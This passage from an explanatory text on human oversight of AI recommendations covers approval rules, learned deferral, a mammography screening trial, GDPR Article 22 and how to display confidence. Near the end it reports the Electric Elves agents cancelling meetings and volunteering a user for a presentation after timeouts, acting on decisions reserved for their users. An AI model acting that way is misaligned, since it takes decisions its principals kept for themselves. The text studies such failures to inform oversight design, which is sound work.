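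Two of the assumptions probably make asking look better than it is. Reviewers refuse some good recommendations, and if they refuse a share *r* of them, this adds *prB* to the loss from asking. At *p* = 97%, asking has a slightly lower loss than applying (2.6 against 3.0), but if the reviewer refuses one good recommendation in ten, the loss from asking rises to 3.6 and applying is better. The miss rate also may not be 53% for every kind of error. A reviewer and a model that rely on the same faulty sensor will tend to make the same mistakes, so the reviewer may miss most of the errors the system is likely to make.

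### Rules based on confidence, impact and novelty

Few designers would estimate *H*, *B*, *c* and *m* for every recommendation, and simpler rules are common. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three patterns in current AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Some agents pause for approval before every action that might have serious consequences. Others act first and let a person inspect the result before it becomes final. A third group works alone until a trigger, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or confidence below a threshold, prompts a request for approval. Operators can often set these rules separately for each task and tool.

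A **confidence rule** sends a recommendation to a person when the system's confidence is too low. It is easy to add because the system already calculates its confidence, but it fails when the system is confident and wrong. Suppose a loose electrode gives a flat signal, and the system is 97% confident that the trainee is relaxed. It starts the siren without approval, although the trainee is close to panic. The rule is only as good as the system's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

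A rule based on **impact and reversibility** requires approval for anything that could do serious harm or that nobody can undo, whatever the system's confidence. This would catch the loose-electrode case if a new siren counted as high-impact. The rule fails when small changes add up. Raising the siren's volume setting by 5% is minor and easy to reverse, but twenty such steps multiply the setting by more than 2.6. Because no single step needs approval, the trainer never approves the total. A cap on the total change, as part of the safety envelope, would fix this. The rule can also delay urgent changes. If the trainee collapses, removing every stressor is a high-impact change to the exercise, but it should not wait for approval.

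A **novelty rule** requires a person's approval when the current case doesn't resemble anything in the data the system learned from. For example, if every past trainee wore a light uniform, the system has no good basis for interpreting the skin readings of someone sweating in a chemical protection suit, though it might still give a confident answer. The rule fails when an unusual case produces familiar sensor data. Beta blockers slow the heart, so a frightened trainee who takes them may have the same pulse as a relaxed one, and the system won't request approval. The rule may also flag many harmless novelties, which wastes the trainer's time.

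The three rules work best together because each addresses a different part of the calculation. Confidence is an estimate of *p*, impact and reversibility largely determine *H*, and novelty is a sign that the estimate of *p* may be worthless.

For very harmful actions, however, there is a good case for always requiring approval, regardless of the system's confidence. In the last row of the table, acting without approval makes sense only if the system is right more than 99.8% of the time. To show this with 95% confidence, a team would need about 1,400 cases in a row without an error for each kind of recommendation. Most teams won't have that much evidence. Approval alone isn't enough, because with a 53% miss rate the same system should still withhold a recommendation unless it is right at least 98.3% of the time. So a sensible rule might combine mandatory sign-off with a minimum standard for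 what reaches the reviewer.

Horvitz also suggests that a system take a smaller action when it is unsure. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. A system could similarly start a siren at low volume or propose half the intended dose increase. This gives up some of the benefit but reduces the harm of a mistake, and it may remove the need to ask for approval.

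### Learning to defer

All these rules depend on the system or the action, and none depends on whether the expert would do better. In *learning to defer*, developers train a model to decide whether to answer a case itself or pass it to the expert.

Each training example contains a past case, the right answer, and an expert's answer. The model can choose any of the usual answers or an extra option, "defer", which leaves the case to the expert. During training, it incurs a penalty if it answers wrongly or defers on a case the expert got wrong. Deferring usually also adds a small fixed penalty for the expert's time. To keep its total penalty low, the model has to learn which cases the expert handles well. The ideal policy is to defer when the expert's probability of being right, minus the fixed penalty, exceeds the model's own.

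A confidence threshold can produce the opposite division of work. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common. In the first, the sensor signal is noisy but the video shows the trainee's face clearly. In the second, the evidence is a change in heart rhythm that people find hard to see.

| | Model is right | Trainer is right | Threshold of 75% confidence | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear face, noisy signal | 80% | 95% | Model decides | Trainer decides |
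| Subtle change in heart rhythm | 70% | 60% | Trainer decides | Model decides |
| Average accuracy | 75% | 77.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

The threshold assigns each case to whichever of the model and the trainer is worse at it, so it performs worse than letting either one decide every case. Learned deferral performs better than either one alone, if we don't count the trainer's time.

The method needs records that include the right answer for each past case. Many projects don't have these, because nobody can observe, for example, what would have happened to a trainee if the siren had stayed off. The records also describe particular experts, so a model that learned when to defer to a trainer with twenty years' experience may defer too often to a new trainer, or to the same trainer later if Bainbridge is right that skills fade without use.

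Deferring a case also differs from asking for sign-off, because a trainer who receives a deferred case usually decides without seeing a recommendation. Automation bias is therefore less likely to affect the decision, but the trainer loses whatever useful information the recommendation contained. A model trained on experts' unaided answers can't predict how well they will review its suggestions. Its developers would need records of reviews to make that prediction.

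### One radiologist or two

A large Swedish trial tested a simpler way to direct experts' attention. In European breast cancer screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which the software Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could also see marks on suspicious areas, after first reading the images without them. They were told to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination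 without AI.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the workload and the number of cancers found, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the full results, including *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due:

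| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The main test was whether interval cancers would rise by more than 20%. They were 12% less common with AI. This difference could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval excluded a rise of more than 18%.

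The interim data show why one reader was enough for most women. Among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, 7% of examinations scored 10, and these contained 208 of the 244 cancers found. Another 76% scored between 1 and 7, and radiologists found only six cancers in these 30,464 examinations. A second reader can help only by catching a cancer the first one missed, so a second reading was far more useful for examinations that scored 10.

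This is good evidence that a risk score can direct expert attention safely, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. The AI also marked suspicious areas, which may explain many of the extra cancers detected. All the readings were done at one centre with one AI product, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

The designers also showed radiologists the scores to exploit automation bias. They hoped that a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms and that a high score would make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. Lång and colleagues inferred from the unchanged false-positive rate that the bias did no harm. That was weak evidence, since a radiologist who trusts a low score too much will miss cancers rather than raise false alarms. The later figures on interval cancers are a better test, and they are reassuring. Lång and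 colleagues still warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the AI.

An obvious next step would be to let the AI clear the lowest-risk examinations alone. In the interim data, leaving examinations with scores of 1 to 7 unread by radiologists would have saved roughly 30,000 of the 46,000 readings and missed six of the 244 cancers. The trial didn't test this, since a radiologist read every scan. Whether missing six cancers is acceptable depends on a judgement about *H* and *c*, which can't be settled from the trial data. Lång and colleagues note that leaving the final decision to radiologists fits existing medical law, while the legal position of an AI that reads alone is uncertain.

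### How often to check a long task

Horvitz's thresholds apply to one decision at a time, but AI-driven adaptations often come in sequence, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. Having a person approve every step would catch mistakes early but take a lot of time, while checking only at the end could mean redoing most of the work.

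In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off for AI agents that do computer tasks. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents, and seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result looked wrong, participants typically went through the history from the beginning to find the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

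The team turned this pattern into a model that places checks so as to minimise the expected time. For every possible next check, it adds up:

1. the time the user needs to confirm the result so far,
2. the expected remaining time if everything is right, multiplied by the probability of that,
3. for each step that might contain the first error, the time to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish the task, multiplied by the probability that the first error is there.

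If each step is right with probability *q*, the probability that the first error comes at the *k*th step after the last check is *q*^(*k* − 1) × (1 − *q*). The program starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each point. Checks should be more frequent when steps are less reliable or repairs are slower, and less frequent when confirmation is slower.

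In the main experiment, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks at times the model chose reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, compared with one check at the end. Participants spent more time confirming but less time finding errors and waiting for the agent to redo steps. Thirty-nine participants preferred the extra checks.

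The extra checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by only 2% when the mistake came in the middle, and they added 4.5% when it came late. The 13.5% figure seems to come entirely from trials in which the agent made a mistake. Each participant did just one trial without an error, and it was not part of the main comparison. At the accuracy rates the team assumed, about a third of such tasks would have no errors, and the extra checks would only add time to those. The average saving in practice would therefore probably be smaller.

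Those accuracy rates match benchmark results for older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Newer agents make fewer mistakes per step, so under the model they would need to ask for approval less often.

The model also assumes that a user who checks will notice any error, an assumption that strongly affected the earlier calculation. But even in the preliminary study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Some of the missed errors were matters of judgement, such as a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links. Expert decisions about training or treatment involve many such judgements.

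Time is the only downside included in the model. This is reasonable for a shopping cart, where the agent can redo a step, but not for events that can't be repeated or undone, such as a trainee's first reaction to a siren or an insulin dose. Zhou, Roy and colleagues suggest that future versions include other downsides, such as money and risk, and require a check before high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's accuracy.

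Participants wanted few checks on tasks they considered trivial, such as filling a shopping cart, but the agent often failed at those tasks, so their preferences were a poor guide to where checks belonged. A trainer who chooses which recommendations need approval might make the same mistake by going by how simple a change looks. Records of how often each kind of recommendation turned out wrong would be a better basis for the choice.

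In the siren system, periodic checks can handle small changes that add up. The trainer would review the state of the exercise after every few adjustments instead of approving each one, and would do so more often at the start of a session, when a wrong stress estimate has the most time to cause trouble.

### When the law requires a person

The law sometimes requires a person to be involved, whatever the result of the calculation. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

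An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such a decision must contain suitable safeguards.

Health data have a stricter rule. Even when an exception allows an automated decision, it may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, again with safeguards. This could affect a system that estimates stress from an ECG or calculates insulin doses. If Article 22 applies to a fully automatic insulin pump, its use would presumably rely on the patient's explicit consent.

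A single siren probably doesn't affect a trainee as significantly as a refused loan affects an applicant. But if the software turned stress scores into a fail mark that lost the trainee a job, Article 22 would very likely apply. The duty therefore depends on how the person is affected, so it is closest to an impact rule and still applies when the system becomes more accurate.

It is harder to say how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but called the weighting of the factors a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that it only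 supplied information and that its partners made the actual decisions.

The Court decided that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly", according to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) gives two reasons for treating the score as the decision. A poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and a different ruling would have left people unprotected. The German court that referred the case had pointed out that SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and that the lender could not have done so because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

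The judgment suggests that having a person at the end of the process is not enough if that person nearly always follows the software. In the Chinese hospital trial of insulin advice, physicians adopted 98.9% of the recommendations. The same adoption rate in a European hospital would raise the question of whether its doses count as automated decisions.

The agreement rate alone probably can't settle this. A physician who examines the patient and checks the dose may agree 98.9% of the time because the advice is good, while a lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may not have looked at anything else. The hospital could strengthen its case by showing that physicians have the relevant information, enough time to use it and the authority to refuse, and that they sometimes do refuse. In radiotherapy, clinicians nearly always choose the adapted plan, but their frequent corrections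 to the outlines are evidence of this kind.

UK law now states the test more directly. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The wording doesn't specify how much involvement is meaningful, but it rules out treating every click on "accept" as enough.

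These rules protect the chance to object after a decision, which the expected-loss calculation leaves out. A reviewer who misses half the errors may not be worth asking beforehand, but a person who hears an objection afterwards may learn facts that neither the system nor the first reviewer had. The EU AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

The EU's rule may also change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would have moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped that change. The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations between the EU institutions come next (White,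 *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 still applies.

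## How should a system show how sure it is?

A trainer with seconds to accept or refuse a siren needs some idea of how far to trust the recommendation. Many systems show their confidence, but the figure is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. Of 100 recommendations shown at 90% confidence, about 90 should prove right. If only 70 do, the system is overconfident, and a trainer who trusts the figure will accept too many bad recommendations. Even a perfectly calibrated system will usually get anywhere from 84 to 96 of those 100 right, so a close check takes several hundred recorded outcomes.

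Machine-learning models don't automatically produce calibrated scores. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the raw scores of modern neural networks as rough guides to uncertainty at best. Developers can correct the scores by comparing them with outcomes in cases the model didn't learn from.

Good calibration isn't enough. A system that is right 75% of the time could show 75% confidence beside every recommendation and be perfectly calibrated, but the trainer would learn nothing about which recommendations to refuse.

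### What is the system sure of?

If the screen shows "Siren: 90% confidence", the figure could refer to the sensor data, the estimate that the trainee's stress is low, or the benefit of the siren.

The chance that an estimate is right can be very different from the chance that the recommended action will help. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the sensors are working. If they are, the stress estimate is right 90% of the time, and if the estimate is right, a siren brings stress into the target range 70% of the time. The chance that all three hold is only about 60%. The 90% shown on the screen accurately describes the stress estimate, but a trainer could easily read it as the chance that the siren will help.

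The trainer also needs to know what the system is unsure about, because different problems need different responses. If an electrode is loose, someone has to reattach it. If the stress estimate is doubtful, the trainer can look at the trainee's face and hands. If only the siren's effect is doubtful, another stressor may work better.

The review *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* describes two causes of doubt about a single estimate: *vacuity*, a lack of evidence, and *dissonance*, conflicting evidence. A disconnected sensor causes vacuity, while a racing pulse with dry skin causes dissonance. Either might leave the software at 50%, but only dissonance is a reason to look more closely at the trainee. The review suggests that clinicians may find this distinction easier to interpret than the usual technical one between noise in the data and gaps in the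 model's knowledge.

In the siren system, Pretolesi and colleagues flag data quality and confidence separately, which helps the trainer tell a sensor problem from other kinds of doubt.

### Percentages, words and colours

| Format | What the trainer might see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "90% confident" | It is often unclear what the 90% refers to |
| Frequency | "Right 9 times out of 10 in similar cases" | It takes longer to read |
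| Words | "Highly confident" | Trainers have to learn what the words mean |
| Coloured band | Green, amber or red | The siren system already uses colours for stress levels |
| Set of possible answers | "Stress is low or medium" | A long list is slow to check |
| Data-quality warning | "Skin sensor loose" | It doesn't show how wrong the estimate may be |

Designers have reasons for choosing one format over another, but little evidence that the format alone makes much difference. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used frequencies because earlier research found that people understand them better than probabilities. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, used words to save effort, but first had to teach participants that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat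 confident" meant 60%. They also cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether blue or orange dots were more common. Showing people how certain an aid was didn't improve their use of its advice, whether the certainty was given as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1.

### Does showing confidence improve decisions?

Zhang and colleagues asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether individuals in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, made a prediction, and then chose between their own answer and an AI model's. Some groups chose without seeing the model's prediction. The model was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%. Half the participants also saw the model's confidence, which was well calibrated.

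Participants who saw the model's confidence chose its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. Showing the confidence therefore helped people to trust the model in the right cases, but it didn't make their final answers more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues think this was because the same cases were difficult for people and the model. The two rarely disagreed when the model's confidence was high, so there was little to correct. Participants were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, even when confidence was low, so anyone going by the confidence figure alone could have done no better than to accept every prediction.

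Zhang and colleagues expect confidence to be more useful when people know things the model doesn't, as a trainer in the room often does. They tested this by giving some participants a fact the model lacked, marital status, but it made no significant difference. The test was weak, since leaving out marital status made the model only one percentage point less accurate.

In a larger experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each mission, they chose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students saw the program's confidence. Every student did half the missions with a basic display and half with a fuller one, which showed how the program scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it considered.

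| | Students accepted right advice | Students accepted wrong advice (miss rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 86% | 28% |
| Fuller display | 91% | 27% |
| No confidence shown | 88% | 27% |
| Confidence shown | 89% | 28% |
| Only missions marked "somewhat confident" | 87% | 26% |
| Only missions marked "highly confident" | 91% | 36% |

(The original article swapped the acceptance rates for the two displays, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025), in *Correction*, put right.)

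Showing the program's confidence made almost no difference overall, but the students clearly used it. When the program was highly confident, they accepted more of both its right and its wrong advice, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

There was also little room for improvement on "highly confident" missions. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 90% of the time, and the rates reported by Tatasciore and colleagues imply that students were right about 88% of the time. On "somewhat confident" missions, accepting every recommendation would have been right 60% of the time, but students reached about 82% by checking for themselves.

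Showing confidence may help more when low confidence should change the user's decision. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots, in which a system gave advice about ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw changing confidence levels followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. Low-confidence advice in that study was right 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct. In Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle task, even the less confident advice was right more often than not. However, some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including the advice that was right.

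Two newer experiments also had conflicting results. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found no benefit from confidence estimates in a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with AI advice, and well-calibrated confidence scores improved their accuracy by 20%. That experiment compared well-calibrated scores with misleading ones, so it better supports making confidence scores accurate than showing them in every system.

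Showing people how confident a system is reliably changes how much they rely on it, but doesn't reliably improve their decisions. A badly calibrated confidence figure is dangerous because people will act on it.

### Does it help to show the reasons?

With the fuller display in the vehicle experiment, students accepted more right advice, made correct decisions about a second faster, found the work slightly easier and trusted the program more. But they were no better at catching wrong advice, even though the display made the errors visible. For example, if the program had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its chart. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that a more transparent display may lead people to rely too much on wrong advice.

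Pharmer and colleagues got some of the benefit more simply, by telling participants before the task which factors the aid used. This led participants to follow its advice more and perform better. Trainers could likewise be told in a briefing which factors the stress estimate uses, without adding anything to the screen.

Knowing how accurate an AI is can make people perform worse, as it did in a cancer-detection task by Kunar, Montana and Watson, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*. The researchers think the information made people rely on the AI too much. An overall accuracy figure can't help people tell a good recommendation from a bad one, so it isn't worth showing next to a decision.

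In a search-and-rescue study by Pretolesi and colleagues, 36 participants worked with a partly autonomous ground robot that showed them options and its uncertainty, then asked for their input. Each participant used one of four displays: a flat map, a 3D view on a desktop screen, virtual reality, or a pass-through headset that placed a 3D model of the scene on a table in the room. Participants then rated the system.

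Participants rated the flat map as significantly easier to understand than virtual reality, by 0.95 points. The pass-through headset reduced workload compared with virtual reality. Ratings of trust and transparency didn't differ significantly between displays. But in a regression across all participants that controlled for negative effects such as motion sickness, those who rated the system as more transparent tended to trust it less.

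Pretolesi and colleagues suggest that seeing too much of a system's inner workings can make it seem less reliable, but their evidence is weak. Their regression explained only about 12% of the variation in trust (adjusted R² = 0.116). It used a stepwise method, which picks predictors by how well they fit and can give unstable results with 36 people. The study also didn't vary the amount of information independently of the display, so it can't show that more information caused the lower trust.

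Lower trust may not be a problem, since a participant who understood the robot's uncertainty might sensibly have trusted it less. The students in the vehicle experiment trusted the program more with the fuller display, but their miss rate stayed at about 27%. Trust ratings are therefore a poor measure of how well a display works, and designers should look instead at which recommendations people accept.

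### Showing a set of possible answers

A system can also show uncertainty by giving more than one answer. If the sensor data fit both low and medium stress, the screen can show both. *Conformal prediction* chooses the set of answers so that it contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance, such as 90%. It works with any model that gives a score to each possible answer.

Suppose the software gives a probability to each of three stress levels: low, medium and high. A developer could build the sets like this:

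1. Collect past cases in which the true stress level is known and which the model did not learn from. Here there are 19.
2. For each case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true level from 1. If it gave the true level 80%, the score is 0.2. High scores mark the cases that the model got badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. Suppose it is 0.65.
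4. For each new trainee, include every level with a score of 0.65 or less, which means every level with a probability of at least 35%.

If the model gives a new trainee probabilities of 80% for "low", 15% for "medium" and 5% for "high", the set contains only "low". If the probabilities are 48%, 40% and 12%, the set contains "low" and "medium", so a trainer would have good reason to look at the trainee before adding a siren.

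If the new case is like the old ones, the score of its true level is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores. The set includes the true level whenever that score is among the lowest 18, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

This guarantee requires new cases to resemble the old ones, so it may fail for the first trainee in a chemical protection suit. It also holds only on average, so the sets could contain the right answer 97% of the time for calm trainees and much less often for frightened ones. A stricter guarantee makes the sets larger, and *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) points out that a 100% guarantee would mean listing every possible answer.

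The simple version can produce an empty set. If the model gives the three levels probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33%, none reaches the 35% cut-off. The trainer would see a blank when the model is least certain, so the screen should show "unable to tell" instead.

### Do sets help people decide?

Cresswell and colleagues tested conformal sets with 450 people on three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. One group had no help, another saw the model's top three answers, and a third group saw a conformal set that was about as likely as the top three to contain the right answer. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three answers on all three tasks. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three.

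The sets were smaller on average, with 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and their size showed how certain the model was. People benefited most when a set contained only one answer. But sets didn't consistently make people faster, and on two of the three tasks the model alone was more accurate than people using its sets. On the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time.

Prediction sets work less well when there are many possible answers. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), 599 participants chose from 1,000 labels for each image. They saw either no prediction, the model's first choice, its top ten choices, or a conformal set. The researchers also blurred or otherwise degraded some images to make them differ from those used to build the sets.

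| Images that were hard for the model | No prediction | First choice | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded, about 30 answers per set | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Degraded, about 91 answers per set | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On hard, degraded images, people who saw only the model's first choice did worse than people with no help. Sets of possible answers avoided this harm, but sets of about 91 answers were no better than no help. On easy degraded images, people did best when they saw only the first choice (89.6%, against 79.5% with sets). On hard images that were not degraded, accuracy was 74.2% with smaller sets and 52.8% with larger ones, although the images with larger sets may also have been harder. A designer might therefore show a single answer when the model is sure, a short set when it is less sure, and no answer when the set would be long.

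*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* raises similar doubts about prediction sets in medicine. It compared the sets with the labels that several experts gave to the same cell images, and found that the sets reliably included the right class but often included unlikely ones too. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a decision maker can't work out how to use a set just from a guarantee about how often sets contain the right answer.

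One solution is to require people to choose from the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) describes an experiment with 2,751 participants in which this produced better results than letting people choose freely. But the requirement can harm someone who would have been right alone, and *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows a trade-off between increasing accuracy and reducing this harm. A forced choice would also prevent a trainer or doctor with a duty to override the system from doing so when an override is most needed.

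### Confidence from language models

A language model can write "I am 90% sure", but this is generated text and needs checking against outcomes like any other score. Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from its behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a benchmark of clinical questions, puts the same multiple-choice question to a model repeatedly and counts its answers. If 90% of the runs choose B and 5% each choose A and C, a threshold of 0.65 leaves only B in the conformal set.

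*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) instead asks medical language models for one answer and uses the probabilities they assign to all the options. The researchers use 30% of each dataset to set a threshold for 90% coverage and test it on the rest. A model can then abstain when its set of possible answers shows too much uncertainty.

Both methods need a fixed list of options and many questions with known answers. A language model that proposes a new scenario in its own words has no such list. Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures its consistency, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

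### When a calibrated figure still misleads

Experts have to combine the system's confidence with their own view of a case. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that a perfectly calibrated confidence figure can make this impossible to do well.

They assume that a rational expert who accepts a recommendation at one confidence level will also accept it at a higher one, as long as the expert's own confidence is no lower. This seems obviously sensible, but it can lead to mistakes. Here is an invented record of 200 siren recommendations:

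| Trainer's own view | System shows 60% | System shows 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 30 of 50 right (60%) | 8 of 20 right (40%) |
| Confident | 30 of 50 right (60%) | 72 of 80 right (90%) |
| All cases | 60 of 100 right | 80 of 100 right |

Suppose a system is perfectly calibrated, and its recommendations are right more often when the trainer is confident. When the trainer is doubtful, a recommendation with 80% system confidence may still be less likely to be right than one with 60%. This could happen when a loose electrode makes the software confident that a visibly shaking trainee is calm.

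If right and wrong decisions matter equally, the trainer does best by accepting everything except the doubtful cases at 80%, which gives 144 correct decisions. A trainer who follows the sensible rule can't do this, because accepting doubtful cases at 60% means accepting them at 80% as well. The best result under the rule is 140 correct decisions, from accepting everything.

The remedy is to calibrate the system separately for each level of the expert's own confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, the system would show 40% instead of 80% when the trainer is doubtful. The trainer has to give a view before the system shows its figure, and the developers need records of both.

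In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the theory with 703 people in a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a hidden card. They then saw a calibrated AI's confidence and could change their guess. The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence aligned with the participants' own by biasing which cards participants saw.

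When a first guess was poor, participants in the better-fitting groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. Fit alone may not explain this difference, because the biased cards also changed how often participants' own evidence misled them. The mathematical problem is real, but recalibrating the AI for the worst-fitting group has so far improved results by only about two points.

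### What belongs beside the accept button

The confidence figure beside the button should refer to the decision the trainer is making. For the siren, the figure should be the chance that sounding it will bring stress into the target range, not the chance that the stress estimate is right. A frequency such as "worked 7 times out of 10 in similar cases" makes this clear. If the system hasn't had enough similar cases to check the figure, it is better to leave it out, because people will rely on an unchecked figure anyway.

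When a sensor fails, a data-quality warning should replace the confidence figure, since a figure calculated from bad data means very little. If the stress estimate is uncertain, the screen could show a short set such as "low or medium". *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* describes a lung cancer prototype in which an ambiguous set means that the measurements don't settle the question. The recommended response is closer monitoring or more tests, with no change in treatment. Similarly, the trainer would watch the trainee for longer before adding a stressor.

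The trainer also needs one short reason and something to check it against, such as the live pulse trace next to "stress is low". Pretolesi and colleagues add the expected effect and how long the change will take to apply. They leave more detailed explanations for the debrief, when the trainer has time to read them. Calibration records, the model's overall accuracy and the weight it gave each signal also belong in the debrief.

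Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that operators who chose their own level of detail were no more accurate than those with a fixed setting. A fixed display is easier to test than one that each trainer can adjust, because every trainer makes decisions from the same information.

For slower decisions, such as changing insulin settings, the system could ask for the expert's view before showing its own. This would provide the records needed for multicalibration. Asking first would probably take too long for a siren, where the trainer may have only a few seconds to respond.

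## What should happen when the expert does not answer in time?

Around 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California let software agents handle some of its office tasks. The project, Electric Elves, gave each user an agent named Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for a presentation and order lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what happened when users didn't reply to Friday.

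An early version of Friday learned rules by asking users what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. When the rules called for asking, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer, which left colleagues in the meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. The team therefore added a time limit, so that Friday acted alone after five minutes without an answer.

This improved matters, but once the agents ran around the clock they made some serious mistakes:

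- Tambe's agent wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- One agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. It had generalised from a few examples and acted when the time limit ran out.

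The time limit contributed to the cancelled research meeting and the unwanted presentation. In both cases, the agent's rules had assigned the decision to the user. The agent made it anyway because the user was slow to answer, although a user's silence doesn't make an agent any better at deciding.

### Planning for silence

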